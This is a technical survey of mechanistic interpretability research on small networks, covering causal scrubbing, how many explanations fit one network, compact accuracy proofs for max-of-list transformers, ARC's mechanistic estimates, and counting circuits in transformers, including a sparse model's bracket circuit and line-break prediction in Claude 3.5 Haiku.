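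The score is most useful for comparing versions of a hypothesis on the same model. Redwood Research also studied how a two-layer language model continues repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier, the model tends to predict B after the next A. In the standard account, one head records the previous token and another uses this record to find what to copy. A simple version of this account recovered only 35% of the loss. The score rose to 86% when the researchers let the second head match three consecutive tokens and added other pathways, so the simple account had missed a good deal.

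It's less clear how high a score needs to be. One of the method's creators later wrote of the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", but added that results around 95% would have made the explanations seem basically correct. They also suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. That would be a good additional test for these tasks, because anyone can generate new bracket strings or graphs and check the answers.

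A false or incomplete hypothesis can also score well. Redwood Research describes two ways this can happen:

- The model may have a useful rule of thumb and another component that suppresses it when it does not apply. On data where the rule always applies, suppression only does harm. A hypothesis that leaves out the suppressing component scrubs away the harm and looks better than it should.
- Two components may make errors that usually push the answer in the same direction. Taking their activations from different inputs lets the errors partly cancel, which improves the scrubbed model for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

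Redwood Research proposes using an adversary as a remedy. The adversary may add any detail to the hypothesis and looks for the addition that changes the scrubbed loss the most. For example, it could require two components to take their activations from the same input. If the score then falls sharply, the original result depended on breaking a link between them. However, the adversary may miss problems, and it works with the same data.

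### Calculation from the weights

The tests described so far run the model on sample inputs. In a small transformer, a researcher can also work directly from the weights, as Huang and colleagues did with attention scores. The result then holds for every input in a stated set, including those nobody has run. Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of their models that find the largest number.

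Running a model on all its inputs can establish its answers with certainty, but it is still a grade 1 test of how the model computes them.

A correct calculation can still be a poor explanation. The 16-million-line program that Huang and colleagues could have written out for a four-layer model would follow the model's weights very closely, but nobody could learn much from reading it. Researchers have to simplify, and each simplification needs either a bound on its error or a separate test. A calculation may also cover only part of the network. For example, we can know exactly where a head attends without knowing what a later MLP does with the result.

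### Many accounts of one network

For some networks, several incompatible explanations pass these tests. Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to enumerate the possible explanations. Their main example was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, the parity of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

They searched for explanations in two ways. In the first search, they listed every possible circuit and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of about 45,500.

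The other search began with two algorithms for computing XOR from simpler gates. Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps and tested these candidates by swapping activations. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and the search found 159 ways to place them in the network, not counting placements that only narrowed another one.

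The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median number of labelled circuits | Median number of placements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

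These counts probably exaggerate the difficulty for the tasks in the first section. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so an explanation has far fewer chances to fail than it would on bracket strings or graphs. The same algorithm in two different sets of neurons also counts as two explanations, which matters for locating a mechanism but less for knowing which algorithm the network uses. However, larger networks had more explanations, and nobody has shown that the problem goes away in transformers.

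Preferring the simplest explanation does not always single one out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, P and Q, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Ablating either node alone to 0 leaves the output correct. The circuits {P}, {Q} and {P, Q} therefore all reproduce the behaviour. The first two are equally simple, and nothing about the network gives a reason to prefer one.

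Patching does settle this case. If we set X to 0 and force P to 1, the real network outputs 1. The output should be 0 if only Q matters, so that account fails. Forcing Q to 1 rules out the account in which only P matters, leaving only {P, Q}. More generally, if at least one account fits perfectly, further tests can only reduce the number that do. This is a good reason to prefer patching and scrubbing to ablation alone. But here we knew in advance which two nodes to test. In a larger network, one pathway may take over from another only on certain inputs, and finding the right intervention is then a research problem in itself.

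Training several copies from different random seeds shows whether an account holds for a whole training set-up or only for one network. In the decompiling experiments, ten copies of one model sometimes yielded as many as four different programs, so an account of one copy could easily have been wrong about another. But if every copy contains the same redundant pathways, they will all be ambiguous in the same way.

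Some ambiguity also comes from the level of detail. A hypothesis with a single node for "is the string balanced?" fits both a network that counts depth and one that deletes matched pairs, and no swap at that node can distinguish them. The researcher has to break the node into steps and test those. At some point the steps will also fit more than one procedure, so the researcher should state the level of detail at which the account stops.

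When several accounts survive testing, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the two-pathway network tested only by ablation, that means reporting that either pathway is enough. In *ScrubID*, Uyar (2026) proposes measuring how much the equally good circuits disagree, which would at least show readers when the choice between them is arbitrary.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Several explanations may be equally useful for predicting or controlling a model, and Méloux and colleagues consider such usefulness a defensible standard. An answer key has to meet a stricter standard. If the key for the two-pathway network listed only P, a method that found Q would get no credit, even though the ablation evidence supports both answers equally well.

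## Finding the largest and second-largest number: accounts checked by calculation

It is easy to measure how often a transformer finds the largest of four numbers by running it, but much harder to calculate that accuracy from its weights. Under this standard, someone who understands the mechanism should be able to do the calculation with far less work than trying every input. Gross and colleagues calculate a guaranteed minimum for the accuracy. ARC calculates a best estimate, which has no guarantee but has to be competitive with random sampling.

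### How a transformer picks the largest number

The transformers that Gross and colleagues trained have a single head and no MLP, so the output depends only on what the head reads and on the last number in the list, whose vector also reaches the output directly. The researchers multiplied out the weight matrices to get a table of how strongly each number attends to every other. In the strongest pattern in this table, the attention score rises steadily with the size of the number being read and barely depends on the number in the last position. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, measured by singular values, which give the strength of each independent pattern in a matrix.

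Increasing a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. On the list 12 47 30 5, the 47 gets over a billion times the weight of the 30. The head then copies the 47, and the model outputs it. Errors are more likely when the largest numbers are close together. On 46 47 46 46, the 47 gets only about 53% of the attention, and small contributions from elsewhere in the network could change the answer. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, on roughly 0.01% of inputs. The 151 models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

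A small change to the task can require more computation. In Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), a public puzzle, one model reads numbers up to 99 as two separate digits. It has two attention layers and has to combine the digits before it can compare the numbers.

### Turning the account into a proof

Each proof by Gross and colleagues combines a mathematical argument with a computer calculation. The argument shows that the calculation's result never exceeds a model's true accuracy, whatever the model's weights. The researchers then run the calculation on a particular model and measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

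Where the account leaves a component unexplained, the calculation gives that component the worst possible value, a method Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. A wrong account can therefore lead to a low bound, but the bound is still valid.

They tried 102 proof strategies, which fall into three types:

| Type of proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
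| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The split into attention, copying and the direct path | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole account | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The percentages are averages over the 151 models. The table shows one of the better of the 100 sub-cubic variants. The most heavily simplified variants guaranteed only around 30%.

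The cubic proof uses combinations of three numbers instead of four. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of different small numbers can't interfere with the answer more than repeating the worst of them would. Proving that the model gets 12 47 30 5 right therefore only requires checking lists with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, such as 12 47 12 5 and 30 47 30 5. The bound is lower than the true accuracy because a list counts as wrong if the model fails on any of these simpler substitutes.

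Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Since attention depends mainly on size, the calculation can group all the numbers well below the largest and use the most harmful one. However, it may add worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one term is +5 when the last number is even and −5 when it is odd, while another term does the opposite. Their sum is always 0, but adding their minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce such losses by moving the part of one term that depends on the shared number into the other term before taking the minimums. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

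The 70.2% bound is more relevant to the mechanism than the cubic proof is, because it depends on the claim that attention rises with size. The cubic proof checks each path by brute force, so it would work even if nobody had noticed this pattern.

Accounts that fit a model better gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. Some proofs replaced the whole attention table with its dominant pattern, and their guarantees tended to be higher for models in which that pattern was stronger relative to the rest. Even for the proof type with the clearest trend, the pattern's relative strength explained only 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

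### Why shorter proofs break down

After the dominant pattern is removed from the attention table, the remainder is very small and looks like noise. But the table is a product of several matrices, and a shorter proof would simplify each matrix separately and then put a limit on the combined error. Gross and colleagues know of no short argument that the separate errors don't reinforce one another, so the proof has to allow for the possibility that they do. The resulting limit is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee *vacuous*, meaning close to 0%. The researchers suspect that in many cases no short, readable argument exists.

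Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to build proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers with one shared list of features. The error bound grows from layer to layer as

error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.01, the bound passes 10 after ten layers, even if most of the real errors cancel. The method gave informative bounds within a single MLP layer of a small language model, but only vacuous ones for the whole model.

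Compact proofs have been more successful on another small task. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, returned to the dispute over group multiplication from the first section. They used an explanation to build an idealised version of the network and calculated how far the right answer outscores the others in it. They then worked out how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. They counted the network as correct on an input only if this difference was too small to change the answer.

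Attempts to get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations failed. A new explanation, which draws on both, was tested on networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of these networks, and the calculation ran three times as fast as brute force. This is strong evidence for the explanation in those 45%, but it is less certain for the rest.

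*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a related approach, using a solver to check whether a circuit extracted from a transformer makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a stated set. Although exhaustive, this check still compares outputs.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

One way to avoid worst-case noise is to give up the guarantee. Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, set out to do this for a model that finds the largest number. ARC has developed the approach under the name *mechanistic estimates*. Such an estimate must follow from the network's structure, not simply generalise from trial runs. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimate can count those 100 results, but extending them to other inputs requires a reason based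 on the network's structure.

ARC judges these estimates in two ways:

- **Error against compute.** ARC compares the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The squared error of sampling shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, so this is a demanding comparison. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC adds noise to the network's weights and averages the error over many altered copies.
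- **Surprise accounting.** ARC adds up the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. A fact that had a 1 in 8 chance of being true costs 3 bits, because 8 = 2³. The total includes the facts that the explanation had to check and anything still surprising about the accuracy afterwards. ARC speaks of *full understanding* when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

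In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, a set of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a challenge for this kind of work. ARC analysed three of the models in detail, all recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number. Each one keeps a short list of hidden values and updates it after every number. AlgZoo also contains transformers, but ARC doesn't name their task or analyse any of them in its post.

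### The 10-parameter network

The smallest of the three networks reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network should choose position 0 when x₁ is larger and position 1 when x₀ is larger. It has two hidden neurons, which it updates by the rule

new values = ReLU(W × old values + V × input),

where W and V are weight matrices and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Rescaling the neurons turns the two input weights into exactly +1 and −1 without changing the network's answers. After x₀, one neuron therefore holds x₀ if x₀ is positive, and the other holds −x₀ if x₀ is negative.

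After x₁, the neurons hold two new values, u and v:

- if x₀ is positive, u = ReLU(x₁ − a·x₀) and v = ReLU(c·x₀ − x₁);
- if x₀ is negative, u = ReLU(x₁ − b·x₀) and v = ReLU(d·x₀ − x₁).

The numbers a, b, c and d are the sizes of the four weights in W. In the trained network, a and d are at most 1, while b and c are at least 1. The score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 is

D = Q·v − P·u,

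where P and Q are positive. The network is right if D is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

If all four weights had size 1 and P equalled Q, then D would be a positive multiple of x₀ − x₁ and the network would be perfect. ARC built such a network by hand. For the inputs 3 and 5 it gives u = 2 and v = 0, so D is negative and the network correctly outputs position 0.

In the trained network the weights are less tidy. D is *piecewise linear*, which means that it follows one linear formula in each of several regions. The formula depends on which neurons are above zero:

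| x₀ | x₁ | Above zero | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above c·x₀ | u | P(a·x₀ − x₁), always negative |
| positive | between a·x₀ and c·x₀ | u and v | (Pa + Qc)·x₀ − (P + Q)·x₁ |
| positive | below a·x₀ | v | Q(c·x₀ − x₁), always positive |
| negative | above d·x₀ | u | P(b·x₀ − x₁), always negative |
| negative | between b·x₀ and d·x₀ | u and v | (Pb + Qd)·x₀ − (P + Q)·x₁ |
| negative | below b·x₀ | v | Q(d·x₀ − x₁), always positive |

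In the four regions with only one neuron above zero, the sign of D is always right, whatever the exact weights. Mistakes can occur only in the two regions around the line x₀ = x₁. The two coefficients in each formula there differ by about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹), so the line where D changes sign is slightly tilted from x₀ = x₁, and the network errs in the thin slivers between the two lines. If the coefficients were equal, the network would make no mistakes in these regions either.

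A pair of independent normal inputs is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full circle. There are two slivers, each with an angle of about ½ × 1/2,048 radians. This gives

error rate ≈ (1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the rate that ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise.

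ARC's surprise accounting for this explanation comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of a, b, c and d is above or below 1;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one neuron above zero;
- 22 bits for the nearly equal coefficients in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

(The sizes of a, b, c and d already imply the comparisons in the second item, so a stricter count would be about 36.) After that, almost nothing about the accuracy remains surprising. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC did not measure the optimisation, so calling this full understanding is still partly a judgement.

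### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC no longer accepts checking every linear region one by one as an explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially as networks get deeper. It used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several cases with one calculation. The resulting accuracy estimates roughly match those from sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than for the smaller one. It also used the analysis to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

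The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found readable roles for five of the neurons. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes on the sum of their old values, and neuron 4 takes on the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it does not. The table follows four of the neurons, in idealised form, as the network reads 12, 47 and 30:

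| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 47 | 12 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Neuron 7 holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Neuron 6 holds the same gap with the previous number left out. After the 30, neuron 7 is at 17, so 30 is not the largest number. But neuron 6 is at 0, so 30 would be the largest if the 47 were left out, which means it must be the second-largest. Neuron 1 holds the same gap with the number two places back left out. ARC calls these quantities *leave-one-out maximums*.

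ARC then built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate, but it needs 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons do not correspond to any of these. Most of the 11 unexplained neurons have dense connections that are hard to separate. Even the five descriptions are approximate, and ARC has not worked out how their errors affect the answer. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

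ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling on this network. Nobody appears to have succeeded, although some readers have made progress. In a reply to the post, Keane found that the network becomes 100% accurate when every input except the two largest is set to zero, so its mistakes depend on the other eight numbers. Keane also showed that if we know which neurons are above zero at each step, the later steps reduce to a linear calculation. To estimate accuracy mechanistically, someone would also need to work out from the weights how often each pattern of active neurons occurs and what accuracy results.

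ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* shows how to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights without running the MLP. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It first approximates the activations with bell curves, then tracks small deviations from them. Training can make other, more complicated deviations important, so the method does not yet work for trained networks. In 2026, ARC launched a contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000 to improve estimates for random networks. AIcrowd, the contest's co-organiser, calls the same problem for trained networks "remarkably hard".

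### Is the standard too strict?

A researcher could reasonably object that understanding requires much less than this. The transformers that find the largest number attend to it and copy it, and activation patching or causal scrubbing could test that account without anyone calculating a guaranteed accuracy. A guarantee of 70% for a model that is right 99.9% of the time is hardly evidence against the account, because the gap mostly reflects the difficulty of ruling out unlikely combinations of small errors.

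I would expect most interpretability researchers to accept this objection to worst-case proofs.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case estimates, which is close to what ARC does. A vacuous bound can mean that the account is wrong, or only that nobody has found a clever enough proof.

The objection is weaker for the 432-parameter network, where 11 of the 16 neurons have no explanation at all, and a more lenient standard would not supply one. Calculation also exposed a weakness in the two earlier explanations of group multiplication, which had seemed convincing until Wu and colleagues tried to derive an accuracy from them. They were testing rivals to their own account, though, and someone else might find a better proof from the older ones. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values compact proofs for a similar reason. A tight bound is a sign that an explanation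 is accurate and a short proof is a sign that it is simple, so vague or bloated explanations do badly.

In another respect, the standard may be too lenient. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation can be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, provided that an algorithm can use it to make good estimates. Such an explanation could predict the accuracy very well and still be useless as an answer key, which needs a readable account and a calculation showing that whatever the account omits makes little difference.

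The 10-parameter network meets both requirements. The transformers that find the largest number come close, since their attention pattern can be read directly from the weights. The main gap is in the copying step. Gross and colleagues can multiply out the matrices to confirm that this step works, but they cannot explain how a vector with 32 entries reliably carries any of 64 different numbers.

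## Counting

Counting requires a contribution from every matching token, whereas an attention head can find the largest number in a list by putting nearly all its weight on one token. Because a head's weights always add up to 1, a head that spreads its attention evenly returns the fraction of tokens that match rather than the number.

Suppose the head reads a 1 at each marked token and a 0 everywhere else:

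| Sequence length | Output with 3 marked | Output with 4 marked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Later parts of the network have to multiply the share by the length to recover the count. An error of 0.01 in the share changes the count by 0.1 at length 10 and by 1 at length 100.

The network also needs information about the sequence's length. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, point out that writing a sequence twice doubles every count but leaves every average unchanged. A transformer layer with no information about position therefore gives the same output for both versions. One remedy is to compare the share with a start marker's share, as the one-layer bracket program from Huang and colleagues does. But both shares shrink as the input grows, so the network has to compare smaller and smaller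 numbers.

### Two ways to fill in a histogram

Behrens and colleagues trained one-layer models on the histogram task, in which the model outputs how often each token occurs in a sequence. The sequences had 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32, and the models had no causal mask or position information. The researchers varied the embedding size d (the length of each token's vector) and the number p of hidden neurons in the MLP.

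The first strategy, *relation-based counting*, compares tokens with one another. In an idealised version, given the sequence A B D D B B, the head at each B gives equal weight to the start marker and to every B, and none to the other letters. There are three Bs, so the marker gets a weight of 1/4. At a D it gets 1/3, and at the A it gets 1/2. The marker's weight is 1/(count + 1), so the MLP has to read only that number, and a single hidden neuron is enough.

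The second strategy, *inventory-based counting*, makes the comparison in the MLP. The head averages all the tokens, which gives 1/6 A, 3/6 B and 2/6 D. At a B, the residual stream also contains the B itself. The MLP needs one neuron for each letter in the alphabet, and each neuron subtracts 1 from its input and replaces negative results with zero. The B neuron receives 1 + 3/6 and outputs 3/6. The A and D neurons receive less than 1 and output zero. Multiplying 3/6 by the sequence length, 6, gives 3, the number of Bs.

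If d is at least as large as the alphabet, every letter can have a vector at right angles to all the others, and their counts do not interfere. Behrens and colleagues worked out which strategy each design can then carry out with the fewest neurons:

| How the head sets its weights | Start marker | Strategy | Hidden neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares tokens, with softmax | yes | relation-based | 1 |
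| Compares tokens, with softmax | no | inventory-based | one per letter |
| Compares tokens, without softmax | yes or no | relation-based | 1 |
| Same weights for every input | no | inventory-based | one per letter |

Softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so any signal that all the tokens share comes through at full strength whatever the count. This prevents relation-based counting unless there is a start marker, which carries a signal that the other tokens do not.

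Softmax helps when d is small and the letters' vectors overlap. It can shrink the weights on non-matching tokens almost to zero, which removes most of the interference. In theory, fewer than ten dimensions are then enough for 32 letters.

The trained models largely followed these predictions. Models with softmax and no marker came close to 100% accuracy only when both d and p were at least about 32. Behrens and colleagues also looked inside some of the successful models. One with a start marker and only two hidden neurons was 99.9% accurate, and its attention to the marker varied with the count. When the researchers fed its MLP artificial mixtures of tokens, the predicted count depended on the marker's share of the mixture and not on which letters were in it. Unlike the idealised version, the trained head gave matching tokens less weight than the others.

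In two models without a marker, the MLP's prediction depended mainly on the share of the letter at the current position, as an inventory would require. These experiments are good evidence about the MLPs, but they test one half of the network at a time on artificial inputs. The researchers did not swap activations between real sequences.

They also could not tell which strategy a model uses when it is large enough for both. The MLP weights in such models showed signs of a mixture of the two. The histogram task is therefore better for checking interpretations against a known answer when the model's size rules out one of the strategies.

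### What longer inputs and larger vocabularies cost

Yehudai and colleagues studied a similar task, in which the model counts how often the last token occurs in a sequence of length n. They proved that an inventory gives the exact count if d is at least as large as the vocabulary. If the vocabulary is at least twice as large as d, the inventory's error on some inputs grows in proportion to √n, whatever vectors represent the tokens.

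Comparing tokens still works with a much smaller d, but the head then produces 1/count, and the MLP has to recover the count from that. 1/99 and 1/100 differ by only about 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues proved that the MLP's width must grow in proportion to n to make this conversion accurately enough.

A single neuron was enough for the histogram task because those models chose among a fixed set of possible counts, each with its own output weights, so the output layer could do the conversion. A model that outputs the count as one number needs the extra neurons in its MLP. The number of output weights in the first case, and of MLP neurons in the second, has to grow with the largest possible count.

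The most-frequent-token task, in which the model outputs the count of the most common token, has a stricter limit. Suppose we write one set of items in the first half of a sequence and another set in the second half. The highest count is two if the sets share an item and one otherwise, so a model that solves the task also determines whether the sets overlap. This is known to require a lot of communication between the two halves. In a one-layer transformer, all of that information has to pass through the attention heads, so their capacity (embedding size × number of heads × bits of precision) must grow in proportion to the vocabulary size or the sequence length, whichever is smaller.

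This argument does not cover deeper models, which can spread information over many positions. For those, Yehudai and colleagues proved only that the network must become increasingly sensitive to small differences in its input, which requires larger weights. This makes exact counting hard to learn, but still possible to express. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, 2025) proves that transformers can express any condition built from polynomial inequalities between counts, such as whether the number of As times the number of Bs exceeds the square of the number of Cs.

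In training experiments, errors rose with the size of the vocabulary until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Models with a larger d, or with more layers and heads, reached that point at larger vocabularies. The rise was fairly steady, so the point where the vocabulary size exceeds d only roughly predicts where counting fails. Models trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed badly on longer ones. Both strategies could fail in this way, and Yehudai and colleagues did not investigate which one their models had learned.

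### Is a decodable depth used?

A counter language is a set of strings that a program can check by keeping one or more running counts. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer models on four such languages. One consisted of balanced strings with a single type of bracket, and the others used two, four or six types that could interleave freely. At each token, the model had to predict every symbol that could legally come next.

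The researchers then trained probes to read the depth of each bracket type from the model's final layer. They call these depths stack-like because each is the height of a stack that grows with every opening bracket and shrinks with every closing one. Even linear probes were highly accurate. When the researchers shuffled the depth labels, accuracy fell to about chance, so the probes had not just memorised their training data. The same probes recovered depth from a model the researchers had compiled from a known bracket program with *Tracr*.

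These checks show that the probes can find depth, but without a comparison with untrained networks, they do not show that the networks learned to represent it during training. Probe accuracy was higher with more bracket types, but Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is because each depth then changes less often, which makes it easier to predict.

They do not claim that the models use the depth. With one bracket type, the correct output depends only on whether the depth is zero, because an opening bracket is always legal and a closing one is legal at any depth above zero. A model could therefore represent the exact depth but use only whether it is zero. To test this, a researcher could replace the activation at depth 1 with one from depth 0 and see whether the model stops allowing a closing bracket. Replacing the activation at depth 4 with one from depth 3 should change nothing.

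Causal evidence of this kind also exists for larger models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined six open-weight models as they counted items, and found the count readable at every depth of the network. The researchers replaced the internal states at the last eight to twelve items with states from a sequence that had a different count. gpt-oss-20b then continued from exactly the new count in 10 of 13 cases, and two other models did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18. Using states from a sequence with the same count had no effect, so at least some of these models use the encoded count.

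However, a readable count does not always reach the output. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes large models' mistakes in counting repeated tokens to a routing failure, meaning that information does not get to where it is needed in the model.

### The bracket-depth circuit in a sparse model

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI traced how one bracket counter works from input to output in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, which makes its computations easier to follow.

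One of their tasks was to close a list with `]` if it is flat and with `]]` if it is nested. In the description below, a *channel* is a single number within a larger vector, such as the residual stream. The circuit works in three steps:

1. **Detecting brackets.** The embedding of `[` writes to three channels of the residual stream. A head in layer 2 combines them into one value that is active at every opening bracket.
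2. **Averaging.** The same head attends evenly to all the tokens so far. It writes the average of the bracket value to another channel, which Gao and colleagues call the list depth.
3. **Applying a threshold.** A head in layer 4 uses the list depth to decide how strongly to attend. It also has an *attention sink*, which absorbs its attention when no token scores highly enough. In flat lists the sink wins, and the head writes almost nothing. In nested lists the depth signal is strong enough to beat the sink, and the head writes a value that favours `]]`.

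No step in this description subtracts closing brackets or multiplies by the length. The "depth" is really the share of tokens that are opening brackets, which predicts two kinds of mistake. The table illustrates them with made-up inputs and a threshold of 0.15:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Share | Circuit's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
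| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |

Gao and colleagues observed both mistakes. They made the model close a flat list with `]]` by putting unmatched brackets in a code comment before it. The full model also closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and these errors closely tracked the drop in the depth channel's value. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so they may average brackets too, but the researchers did not trace a circuit in them.

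In its simplified form, the circuit has 7 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and 4 connections, but its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The simplified version also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 connections.

Some of the omitted parts amplify signals that the circuit already contains. For example, layer 3 writes to the depth channel in a pattern that closely follows layer 2's. Gao and colleagues removed this contribution and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. To check that layer 3's contribution was redundant, they replaced it with a linear function of layer 2's signal. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it, so the two signals are mostly but not entirely redundant.

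### How far to trust the sparse circuit

Gao and colleagues found their circuits by pruning the model on each task and fixing the removed nodes at their average values. They acknowledge that the circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. A February 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, extracted a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". In other circuits, some nodes had different roles before and after pruning.

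Another of its tests was choosing between "him" and "her" in sentences with two names. The researcher pruned the model on sentences where the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by looking at either name. Many of the resulting circuits used the wrong name and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences.

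The replication does not refute the bracket circuit, because it used language tasks rather than brackets and set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages. The full model also made the mistakes that the bracket account predicted, and this evidence does not depend on pruning. It most strongly supports the claims about the average and the threshold. It is weaker evidence that a handful of channels performs nearly all of the computation, since a larger set of channels computing the same average would make the same mistakes.

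Most of the sparse model also remains unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used a language model to write short descriptions of when individual MLP weights matter. In one of OpenAI's sparse models, about 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a description that held up reliably on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, a small dense model.

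### Counting characters in a production model

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies a counting task that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production language model, learned from ordinary text. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To continue one, the model has to predict a line break when the next word will not fit. In one example, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50, so "tin" fits but "aluminum" does not. The model receives tokens of varying length, and the input does not include their character counts.

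The account has three main steps:

1. **Estimating the count.** Heads in the first two layers use the previous line break as a reference point. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the line break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. From this pattern it estimates how many tokens the line contains, multiplies by the average length of about 4 characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads make the switch at different distances.
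2. **Comparing it with the line width.** Later heads transform the count so that it matches a line width slightly larger than itself. They therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads respond at different distances from the end, which makes the combined estimate more precise.
3. **Deciding whether the word fits.** Near the end of the model, the space remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that do not.

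Causal tests support the account. Removing the part of the activations that represents the count greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the count with that of a shorter or longer line changed whether the model predicted a break. Gurnee and colleagues also found that inserting `@@`, which marks positions in records of code changes, disrupted the prediction. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to this string. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

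As in the small models, attention heads in Haiku recover a count by averaging, with a special token as a reference point. The line break plays much the same role as the start marker in the histogram task, and `@@` causes errors much as stray brackets do in the sparse model. But Haiku spreads the calculation over many heads, each covering a limited stretch of text, which should protect it from the dilution that makes the bracket circuit fail on long lists.

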